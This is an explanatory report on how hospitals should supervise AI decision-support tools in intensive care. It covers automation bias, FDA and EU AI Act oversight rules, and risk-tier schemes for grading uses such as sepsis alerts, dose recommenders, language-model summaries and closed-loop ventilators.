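# Clinician oversight of AI decision support in intensive care: matching supervision to risk

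## AI tools in intensive care and what it means to oversee them

AI decision support in intensive care is software that uses a model trained on data from earlier cases to give clinicians a warning, prediction, summary or recommendation about a patient. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, reject, correct or stop what such a tool does. Dense data and urgent decisions attract developers to intensive care. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) point out that these same features make errors more serious.

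### The unit and its staff

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs no longer work well enough to keep them alive. The World Federation of Societies of Intensive and Critical Care Medicine, quoted in *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, defines an ICU as a unit that provides specialised medical and nursing care, extra capacity for monitoring, and several ways of supporting failing organs. The most obvious difference from a general ward is staffing. Under the Japanese definitions in *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, an ICU has one nurse for every two patients and a physician on site around the clock, while a nurse on a general ward looks after seven or ten patients.

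The bedside nurse watches the monitors, gives the drugs and is often the first to notice a change. A junior doctor, or resident, examines several patients and proposes their treatment. A senior intensivist, also known as an attending or consultant, is responsible for everyone in the unit. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025), in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, describe six ICUs of roughly 10 to 14 beds, where 8 to 12 nurses and 6 to 8 physicians worked each morning shift. Each junior doctor covered up to five patients. Senior doctors had to sign off junior doctors' decisions, and nurses needed a physician's sign-off before giving medication. An AI tool's output therefore enters an existing chain of human checks. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote observed only mornings, which are probably among the better-staffed hours.

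Checking anything in intensive care is hard, partly because there is so much data to check it against. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) describes how monitors, life-support devices, laboratory tests, scans and clinical notes continuously add to the record. Much of this data is abnormal because the patients are very ill, and staff learn which abnormal numbers to accept. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven nurses and junior doctors from the ICU of a Bristol teaching hospital. One doctor told them that "we all miss things in the data". A nurse said that a blood pressure of 120/80, normal for most people, is quite abnormal for some patients.

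Several of the seven also insisted that they need information that no record holds. One doctor said that you have to stand at the end of the bed and look to judge whether a patient is well enough to leave. The sample is small, comes from one hospital and includes no senior intensivists, but the point matters for oversight. A clinician who checks a tool's output by reading the screen will miss most of what the tool misses, but can get information the tool lacks by going to the bedside.

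In the shifts that Bienefeld and colleagues recorded, staff overlapped by half an hour at handover, which gives a junior doctor with five patients six minutes to hand over each one. A doctor in Bristol described coming back to the unit and struggling to work out the current problem of a patient who had been there a long time. A doctor in that position may also be tired, and Pinsky and colleagues note that fatigue and heavy workload reduce a clinician's awareness of what is going on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch an imperfect tool's errors when the tool has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. All three conditions can be present towards the end of an ordinary night shift in intensive care.

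### Four tools around one patient

An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg, has pneumonia. She develops sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. Her sepsis then worsens to septic shock, which kills up to 40% of patients. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* gives the accepted criteria for septic shock: blood pressure stays low enough to require a vasopressor, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are in trouble, stays above 2 mmol/L even after adequate fluid. A vasopressor is a drug, such as noradrenaline (norepinephrine), that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

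Her doctors must act quickly. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, recommends giving antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour of recognising the shock. It suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for her. It recommends noradrenaline as the first vasopressor, with an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat). The panel rated its certainty about the fluid figure as low and told clinicians to adjust the volume to the patient and keep reassessing, because both too little and too much do harm. A doctor checking a recommended dose may therefore have no single correct number to compare it with.

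Four example tools recur from here on, and this patient could meet all of them within a day.

The first tool, the sepsis alert, uses routine measurements to estimate the chance that a patient has sepsis or soon will. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) describes one predictor that needs only six: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, and the upper and lower blood pressure readings. Staff get a warning when the estimate crosses a threshold, which someone has to choose. A low threshold produces false alarms, which take nurses away from other patients and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. A high one misses cases, and if the woman's case is missed, she could lose the first hour of treatment.

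Once she is in shock, a dose recommender uses her blood pressure, lactate, weight, previous fluids and current noradrenaline rate to suggest a volume of fluid and a vasopressor dose for the next few hours. Too little of either leaves her organs short of blood. Excess fluid can collect in her lungs, and de Lazzaro and colleagues report that aggressive fluid treatment has been associated with higher mortality in some patients. Too much vasopressor can cut off blood to the fingers or the gut. These harms build up over hours, and litres of fluid are slow to remove.

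Before the morning ward round, when the team visits each bed and sets the day's plan, a language model (an AI system that generates text) writes a summary of a patient's case, about a page long, from her notes, test results and drug chart. It composes the summary from statistical patterns in language, so a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. Devanand and colleagues accept this use only if clinicians verify the summary against the clinical record. If the summary leaves out her severe reaction to penicillin years ago, no sentence will look odd, and the whole team may plan her antibiotics from it. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI-written notes, also notes that the text itself often gives no sign of omissions or shifts of emphasis.

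The last tool is a ventilator, which pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. An ordinary ventilator keeps the settings that staff give it. This one measures pressure and flow in the breathing tube, carbon dioxide in the air she breathes out and oxygen through a probe on her finger, then changes its own settings within limits set by staff. This is called closed-loop control. Some such machines run on fixed rules and contain no learned model, but the staff who supervise them face much the same task. The learned models for ventilation that de Lazzaro and colleagues review mostly aim to advise clinicians on settings, and researchers have tested them largely on stored records. A closed-loop ventilator directly changes the breaths a patient receives, and a breath that is too large or too forceful can injure the lung. For patients with severe lung injury, the Surviving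 Sepsis Campaign sets a goal of 6 mL per kilogram for each breath and an upper pressure of 30 cm H2O. In the same guideline, the campaign warns that finger probes are less accurate in patients in shock and in people with darker skin. A probe that reads too high could lead the machine to turn her oxygen down when she needs more.

### Advice, instructions and two kinds of error

An advisory output is one that a clinician may weigh and reject before anything happens. The summary is advisory, and so is a displayed dose that the doctor must order separately. A directive output tells staff what to do or starts an action, so staff need a reason not to follow it or must intervene to stop it. The ventilator's output is the most strongly directive, because the breath arrives unless somebody stops it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes the same distinction with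 two phrases common in this field. A "human in the loop" reviews the output and decides how to use it, while a "human on the loop" reviews what the tool has done after it acts.

Whether an alert is advisory or directive depends on the unit's rules as well as the software. A sepsis alert that reads "raised risk" is advisory, but it becomes directive if a local rule requires the nurse to either start the sepsis protocol or write down why not.

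An override is a clinician's decision to reject, change or stop what the tool proposes or does. The junior doctor overrides the dose recommender by withholding a litre of fluid, and the nurse overrides the ventilator by returning it to fixed settings. Escalation means asking a more senior clinician, or a second one, before acting, as when the nurse rings the junior doctor, who wakes the intensivist. ICU staff also use "escalation" for moving a patient to more intensive treatment, as some of the nurses in Bristol did, but here it always means asking another clinician.

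Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts an older definition, in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a shortcut people take instead of looking for themselves. Automation bias leads to two errors.

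A commission error is following wrong advice. The recommender proposes another litre of fluid. The junior doctor has just heard crackles in the woman's lungs, a sign that fluid may be collecting there, but gives the litre anyway. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* raises the concern that clinicians may go along with a recommendation that conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Withholding treatment can also be a commission error. Lyell and colleagues counted it as one when someone left out a safe medicine because of a false alert.

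An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt. Earlier in the evening the woman's skin was mottled and she seemed confused, but the sepsis alert did not go off and the nurse decided to wait. Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, describes a nearly identical scene in which a newly qualified nurse delays reporting a subtle decline because the system had not flagged anything.

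Distrusting AI advice does not solve the problem. In Limongi's other scene, a nurse on a night shift gets her third sepsis alert about patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses such alerts by reflex. The hospital would record each dismissal as an override, even though she used no judgement, and sooner or later one of those alerts will be right. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

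### Presence is not checking

The hospital could truthfully report that a clinician was responsible for every one of these outputs even if nobody had checked them. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" and adds that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems. Even evidence that somebody opened the right page doesn't prove that they checked the output properly. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

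Duke Health's *Comment* summarises four conditions that Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set for a clinician's presence to count as oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The junior doctor at the woman's bed at four in the morning may never have learned what the dose recommender leaves out of account. She may have the authority to refuse its advice but not know how to switch the ventilator out of automatic mode. A gap in any of the four conditions is enough to make her review a formality.

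However willing clinicians are, they can't oversee these tools without enough time. Suppose, using invented but modest figures, that checking one summary against the record takes ten minutes, and that the recommender issues a new dose every hour, which takes three minutes to consider. For five patients over eight hours, a doctor would spend 50 minutes on summaries and two hours on doses. That is a third of an eight-and-a-half-hour shift, not counting sepsis alerts. The ventilator may change its settings many times an hour, and nobody could approve each change. If a hospital orders its staff to check everything equally, they will still ration their attention, privately and under pressure.

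Supervision therefore has to be allocated, preferably in advance and openly. *Balancing Innovation and Control* acknowledges that human oversight of every output is not always practical or necessary, and proposes making oversight proportionate to the harm a patient could suffer. In this report, proportional supervision means oversight that gets stricter with the harm an error could do, the difficulty of undoing it and the tool's freedom to act. Published schemes translate these factors into risk tiers and autonomy levels. The drawback is that some outputs will get only a light check, and some errors among them will reach patients.

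The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* hold that greater potential harm calls for more human oversight, and that tools whose output passes through a clinician generally rank as lower risk. A hospital could follow both positions by assigning a clinician to a dangerous tool, rating the tool as safer for that reason, and then relaxing its oversight. AMIA warns that "clinician checks output" is not enough. The clinician lowers the risk only by catching errors, and it takes experiments to find out how often clinicians do so. For each of the four tools, a hospital has to decide how much checking the use deserves and how it would find out that the checking had stopped.

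## Finding out which oversight rules apply to a tool

Before a hospital decides how closely to supervise a tool, it should find out what the law already requires. The requirements depend largely on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. If it does, most of the duties fall on the maker and a few on the hospital. The law gives doctors much less guidance on how carefully to review an individual recommendation.

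### United States: when decision support counts as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. The guidance itself is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets are law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all of them:

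1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
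4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In intensive care, many tools will fail Criterion 1 because so much of the data comes from monitors. The FDA treats a single blood pressure result as medical information, but it treats repeated measurements from a monitor as a pattern. Routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not count as a pattern, but hourly readings can. The agency's examples of devices include software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements from a patient's record to detect deterioration.

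Under Criterion 3, the FDA accepts software whose recommendations inform or influence a decision, but not software that provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". For example, a program can meet the criterion by ranking treatment options for a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. However, a program fails if it estimates the risk of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and then indicates the antidote for patients at high risk.

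The FDA's distinction differs from the one between advisory and directive outputs at the bedside. The FDA could regard one specific dose as a directive even if the tool only displays it, so a hospital can't determine a tool's legal status just by asking whether staff are free to ignore its output.

### Why urgency makes a tool a device

A tool for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, however well its maker explains it. The FDA reasons that clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Its underlying concern is automation bias, which it says increases under urgency because people can't adequately consider other information. The only work it cites on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M.L. Cummings. The argument is plausible, but the FDA provides no measurement of how much urgency affects hospital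 clinicians.

How actively the FDA oversees a tool can depend on how far ahead it predicts. The agency does not intend to actively regulate software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events. But software that uses the same inputs to predict that risk for the next 24 hours remains a focus of its oversight.

The second pair concerns the risk of death. Software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan beforehand, falls under the lighter rules. Software that uses near-real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay, so that staff can intensify care immediately, falls under the stricter ones. These two tools differ in their data as well as their urgency, so they show the effect of urgency less clearly than the first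 pair. Most tools an ICU buys will resemble the second example in each pair.

Some of the lightly treated examples meet the legal definition of a device, but the FDA offers them "enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The policy covers software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets all the other criteria. One example recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

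For the woman with septic shock, software that recommended noradrenaline, the guideline's first choice, might pass that part of the test. Software that recommended a volume of fluid would be less likely to pass, because the panel had low certainty about the volume. The urgency of her treatment would still be a problem for both.

The FDA's January guidance moved the time factor from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 but left the agency's overall approach unchanged, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) likewise found that the FDA had moved automation bias to Criterion 4. Some law-firm notes on the guidance could give a hospital the wrong idea. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, for example, reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation and time-critical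 decisions, which expands how clinicians can use software that is not a device. That is accurate for Criterion 3 but leaves out the change to Criterion 4.

The text supports Covington and Cooley. In the current version, the FDA says it considers both the level of automation and how time-critical the decision is when applying Criterion 4. The 29 January correction removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions on two pages, to match the 6 January changes, but kept time-criticality as a factor. The agency still lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device that fails "Criterion 3 or 4", partly because the alarm supports a time-critical decision.

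Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical", so it is unclear how urgent a decision has to be to qualify. The FDA's examples treat 24 hours as time critical and 90 days as not. Yet in another example, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can be a non-device, provided that it also meets Criterion 4. A recommender that issues an hourly fluid volume and vasopressor dose to a patient in shock is very different. If a tool falls between these two, the hospital should ask for the maker's written reasoning about its status.

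A tool can count as a device even when the decision it supports is not urgent. The FDA also recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they used and which inputs are missing for the patient in question. It describes a mammogram follow-up tool that was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites and supports no urgent decision. The tool still counts as a device because clinicians cannot see which information from the record it considers or which variables drove the recommendation. A hospital can ask any vendor for this information, whether or not the tool is a device.

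### What US law asks of hospitals

American device law mainly binds the maker, which may need FDA clearance or approval before selling a device, depending on what the device is. Hospitals have a narrower duty under the federal reporting rules. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the maker within ten working days. The rules do not specify who in the unit should review a recommendation or how.

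The clinician's review matters even more for software outside device regulation. Such software is exempt partly because its design lets a professional examine the basis for its advice, but the FDA does not check whether clinicians on the ward do so. A hospital that takes "not a device" to mean a tool is safe enough to check lightly has misunderstood the exemption.

How to regulate tools that hospitals build themselves is also in dispute. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports on a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner. He argues that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan, but it is still a proposal,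 so hospitals cannot rely on it.

### European Union: what the maker must build in

The European Union applies two laws to AI in medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) governs devices in general, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment, but makers of most devices in Class I, the lowest class, can declare conformity themselves.

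Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, an organisation can't comply by writing a procedure that tells a human to check the output, because the system itself has to make the check possible.

Under the second paragraph, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from intended use or foreseeable misuse. The maker of a dose recommender could probably foresee, for example, that a tired doctor might accept doses without reading the reasons.

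The third paragraph requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises this as a requirement for proportional measures. This is the clearest legal basis for proportional supervision. The paragraph does not mention how hard an error is to undo, although a sensible risk assessment would. The maker either builds an oversight measure into the system or specifies it for the "deployer" to carry out. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which in an ICU is normally the hospital.

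The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
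- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The last two items differ greatly between tools. A doctor can disregard a recommended litre of fluid by not ordering it, but no software control can reverse it once the patient has received it. A nurse can interrupt a closed-loop ventilator at any moment, but a ventilator that simply stopped would leave the patient without breaths, so its safe state would have to be something like a return to fixed settings. A purchaser should ask the maker to demonstrate that change with a nurse operating the controls.

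A fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm the result, but only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. The Act has no similar rule for a dangerous drug dose.

Regulators have no settled way to test for all this. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the ventilator has a stop control, but finding out whether a nurse notices the problem and uses the control in time takes observation or an experiment. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, goes through the article paragraph by paragraph. It may help makers, as well as hospitals that want to question them.

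### What the hospital must do, and from when

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

The hospital must also monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the maker or distributor. It must also report serious incidents and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Before introducing the system, it must tell affected workers, such as the nurses who will respond to a sepsis alert, and their representatives.

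These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Makers and standards bodies were not ready for the original staged deadlines, and an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk obligations now start on 2 August 2028 for products under existing EU product laws, including medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so an ICU tool with that purpose could be subject to the earlier deadline.

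Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline generally has to meet the new requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick. A private hospital that buys a recommender in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the Act's oversight duties applying. The hospital can still write the functions in Article 14 into the purchase contract.

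A hospital can also take on the maker's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, becomes its provider if the change makes the system high-risk. For example, a unit might tell its staff to use an ordinary chatbot to choose antibiotics. If the company that sells it did not intend it for treatment decisions, the hospital may have to answer for the chatbot's design as well as its use.

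The table applies the rules as of early December 2026 to the four example tools. A tool's exact status depends on its stated purpose and its data, so the entries are starting points for a conversation with the maker.

| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Device. The FDA lists sepsis alarms as an example. | Normally a high-risk medical device. Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028. |
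| Dose recommender | Very likely a device if it gives specific, urgent doses for shock. A tool that offers several fluid options from daily blood tests may escape. | Normally a high-risk medical device, with the same starting date. |
| Language-model summary | Probably not a device if it only summarises the record for review. It becomes one if it interprets monitor signals or gives an urgent diagnosis. | Depends on the maker's stated purpose. High-risk if it is a device that needs a notified body. |
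| Closed-loop ventilator | Device. It analyses signals from the patient and acts on them. | Medical device. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028 if it uses a learned model, but not if it runs only on rules that people wrote. |

As the ventilator example shows, relying on the definition of AI might oddly bring only one of two machines under Article 14, even though both need the same supervision.

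### The proposal to move devices out of the Act's direct requirements

The European column may change before 2028. Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into Sections A and B. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, including medical devices. Products in Section B are exempt from most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, but the Commission can later add the requirements for makers to the law for each type of product.

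On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the rules for medical devices and laboratory tests. The proposal would move the device laws to Section B, which Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes as making device rules the primary framework for AI in these products. An evaluation had concluded that the existing device rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026).

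The EU institutions had already disagreed about the same move during the Omnibus negotiations. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) records that in March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move every product law in Section A, including the device laws, to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* explains that the Council, which represents national governments, wanted devices to stay under both sets of rules. The final Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. It also allowed the Commission to limit AI Act duties that duplicate a sector's own rules.

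Device makers have a reasonable case for the move. They must now show that one product satisfies two laws with overlapping requirements for risk management and documentation. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that human oversight and the other safeguards would remain, and that notified bodies that already understand medical devices would assess them within the device process. If that worked as described, patients would lose little and useful tools might arrive sooner.

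The argument against a transfer to device law is that the safeguards would depend on rules that lawmakers have not yet written. The MDR requires makers to reduce the risk of user error, but it has no equivalent of Article 14's list of what an overseer must be able to do. The safeguards that MedTech Europe names are also duties on makers. For bedside supervision, the more serious objection seems to be that a transfer could drop the hospital's duty under Article 26 to appoint trained people with authority, unless lawmakers put that duty elsewhere.

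RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposed text. On 25 November, Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the full Parliament would vote in December. That vote alone can't change the law, because Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, 2025). The proposal had not become law by early December 2026, so hospitals should plan for Article 26 while watching the outcome.

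### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia has official guidance for clinicians who use AI tools, the *AI Clinical Use Guide*, published in 2025 by the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care. It advises them to understand a tool's intended use and limits before using it with a patient, apply their own judgement to its output, and keep monitoring its performance afterwards. The guide is closer to bedside practice than the FDA's criteria, but it covers all of healthcare and does not set different levels of supervision for AI used with a ventilator and AI that writes a summary.

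The United Kingdom is reconsidering its rules. Its medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, which reported on 10 September 2026. The commission recommends staged authorisation, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). New models would first operate under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation after being shown to be safe in real use. The commission also recommends monitoring throughout a device's working life and stronger enforcement powers. The government has not yet responded, so these recommendations do not bind hospitals.

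The commission also recommended that contracts between makers and healthcare providers set out each side's risk controls, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The aim is to avoid leaving frontline staff "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. Another recommendation is that the MHRA give makers guidance on human factors, meaning how people actually work with equipment. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, welcomes this recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

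Existing MHRA guidance partly covers summarisation tools. HTN reports that the agency does not regulate some products as devices if they are intended solely to transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A tool that summarises a whole ICU record is not quite the same, so a hospital should not assume that it is exempt. Even for exempt products, the MHRA tells users to consider what information and practices they need for safe deployment, and the hospital has to work these out itself.

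### What the rules leave to the unit

Criterion 4 in American law and Article 14 in European law deal with whether clinicians are able to review an output, but don't establish that they actually review it. Article 26 goes further by requiring that the people overseeing the tool have competence, authority and support, but it leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources. None of these rules sets a time for reviewing a dose or a maximum number of patients per reviewer. They also don't specify who takes over when the usual reviewer is busy with a cardiac arrest, or whether a nurse must record why she dismissed an alert.

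Some of these omissions are sensible, because a legislature can't set a review time that suits every ICU, and a rigid rule could take a nurse away from a sicker patient. But a hospital can therefore buy a compliant device, follow the instructions and still supervise it poorly. Negligence law may deal with the consequences after a patient is harmed, but by then it is too late to plan how staff should have supervised the device during that shift.

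Legal status is also a poor guide to how much checking an output needs. The language-model summary may fall outside device regulation, but a missing allergy could seriously harm the woman. The sepsis alert is clearly a device, but a nurse who has just examined the patient may be able to dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. The hospital has to grade each use itself, including those that no regulator has reviewed.

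## Grading each use by harm, reversibility and freedom to act

A hospital that has to grade its own uses of AI can borrow from two recent schemes. Devanand and colleagues sort uses of language models into three risk tiers by how much harm an error could do and how hard it would be to undo. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts uses into five autonomy levels by how far the software can go before a person approves its actions.

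Harm and freedom to act often rise together, but not always. Software that only writes text can still mislead a whole team, while software that books routine follow-up tests by itself may do little damage. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats clinical risk as "partially independent" of autonomy for much the same reason. A unit should therefore grade each use separately for harm and for freedom to act.

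### Three risk tiers

Devanand and colleagues judge a use by three criteria: how much a wrong output could harm the patient, whether staff could reverse a decision informed by the output, and how much independent judgement a clinician needs to interpret the output and act on it safely.

Tier 1 is low-risk work in which errors are easy to notice and undo, such as drafting discharge summaries, handover notes and records of family meetings, or preparing teaching material. Clinicians may use a language model informally for these tasks, provided they read the draft before using it and keep identifiable patient data out of public chatbots.

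Tier 2 uses inform a clinician's reasoning but don't determine the treatment. Examples are explaining a guideline, comparing classes of drug, writing a checklist and summarising a complicated case before the ward round. The clinician must check the output against the patient's record or an authoritative source. The paper compares these outputs to information from a reference book or a junior colleague, and calls for hospitals to issue guidance on such uses.

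Tier 3 covers drug dosing, ventilator settings, blood-pressure treatment adjustments, survival predictions, triage and end-of-life decisions. Devanand and colleagues consider language models inappropriate for these tasks in routine care and would allow them only in governed research or a controlled pilot with formal oversight, however busy the unit is or confident the answer sounds.

The authors agreed on these tiers through rounds of discussion, drawing on a search of literature from January 2020 to January 2025. They did not test whether the tiers prevent errors, or whether two clinicians would put the same task in the same tier. They describe the framework as "hypothesis-generating", not a guideline ready for practice. It is best read as the opinion of six specialists, most of them in intensive care, based on literature that predates today's language models.

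### The decision aid and its conflicting answers

To assign a tier, a clinician answers three questions:

1. Could an error directly harm the patient? "Yes" points to Tier 2 or 3, and "no" to Tier 1.
2. Is the decision reversible if it is wrong? "Yes" points to Tier 1, and "no" to Tier 2 or 3.
3. Does acting on the output require autonomous clinical judgement? "Yes" means Tier 3, and the clinician stops. "No" means Tier 2 or below.

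Suppose a language model proposes doubling the noradrenaline rate for the woman with septic shock. Too much could cut off blood to her fingers or gut, so the harm question points to Tier 2 or 3. But noradrenaline wears off within minutes once a nurse turns the pump down, so the reversibility question points to Tier 1. The aid has no rule for combining the two answers.

The question about judgement doesn't clearly resolve the tie. Choosing a noradrenaline dose takes clinical judgement, but so does acting on a ward-round summary, which the authors put in Tier 2. Read literally, the question would put almost every clinical use in an ICU in Tier 3. It is more workable if read as asking whether the output would replace the clinician's judgement, as a proposed dose would but a summary of test results would not. The authors don't state this reading, but it fits their examples.

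They do supply one helpful rule, that any output informing a decision about a patient's management is at least Tier 2, however the session with the model began. They added it partly because of "tier creep", in which a clinician drifts from a low-risk task to a riskier one without noticing. The rule rules out Tier 1 for the noradrenaline dose, but it sets only a minimum. The dose belongs in Tier 3 because their list of Tier 3 tasks includes drug dosing.

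For a use that is not on any list, such as suggesting when to repeat a lactate test, the unit still needs a way to combine conflicting answers about harm, reversibility and freedom to act. The safest way is to use the strictest answer. Device regulators have a precedent in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's risk categories (IMDRF, 2014), where software that fits more than one category goes in the highest.

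A further difficulty is that Tier 2 outputs "must not directly guide patient management", yet the aid's Tier 2 checks include whether a senior clinician has reviewed any output "informing patient management". If none has, the clinician must escalate before acting. The minimum rule implies that Tier 2 outputs may inform management but not directly guide it.

At the bedside, it can be hard to tell whether a summary has informed a decision or guided it. Suppose a doctor reads in a summary that a patient's kidneys are getting worse, checks the laboratory results and then lowers an antibiotic dose. The summary has informed her decision, but it would have guided the decision if she had lowered the dose because the summary recommended it. The software may have produced the same page in both cases, so the tier would depend on what the doctor did afterwards, which nobody can grade in advance. A unit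 can at least limit the problem by configuring the tool to leave out recommendations. Devanand and colleagues suggest instructing the model not to provide dosing or treatment decisions.

The aid also needs a question about whether errors are easy to notice. Tier 1 depends on this, but none of the three existing questions covers it. A handover note is a Tier 1 task, yet a missing penicillin reaction would be as hard to spot there as in a ward-round summary.

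*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) deals with this better. It proposes an alternative four-tier scheme in which a hospital considers the clinical risk, the urgency of the task, whether a clinician can verify the output, and how much the task depends on judgement in context. The tiers become stricter when the patient is unstable, when data are incomplete or unreliable, or when the tool is used outside the conditions it was validated for. Most ICU patients are unstable, so under this scheme an ICU would often start from a stricter tier than an ordinary ward.

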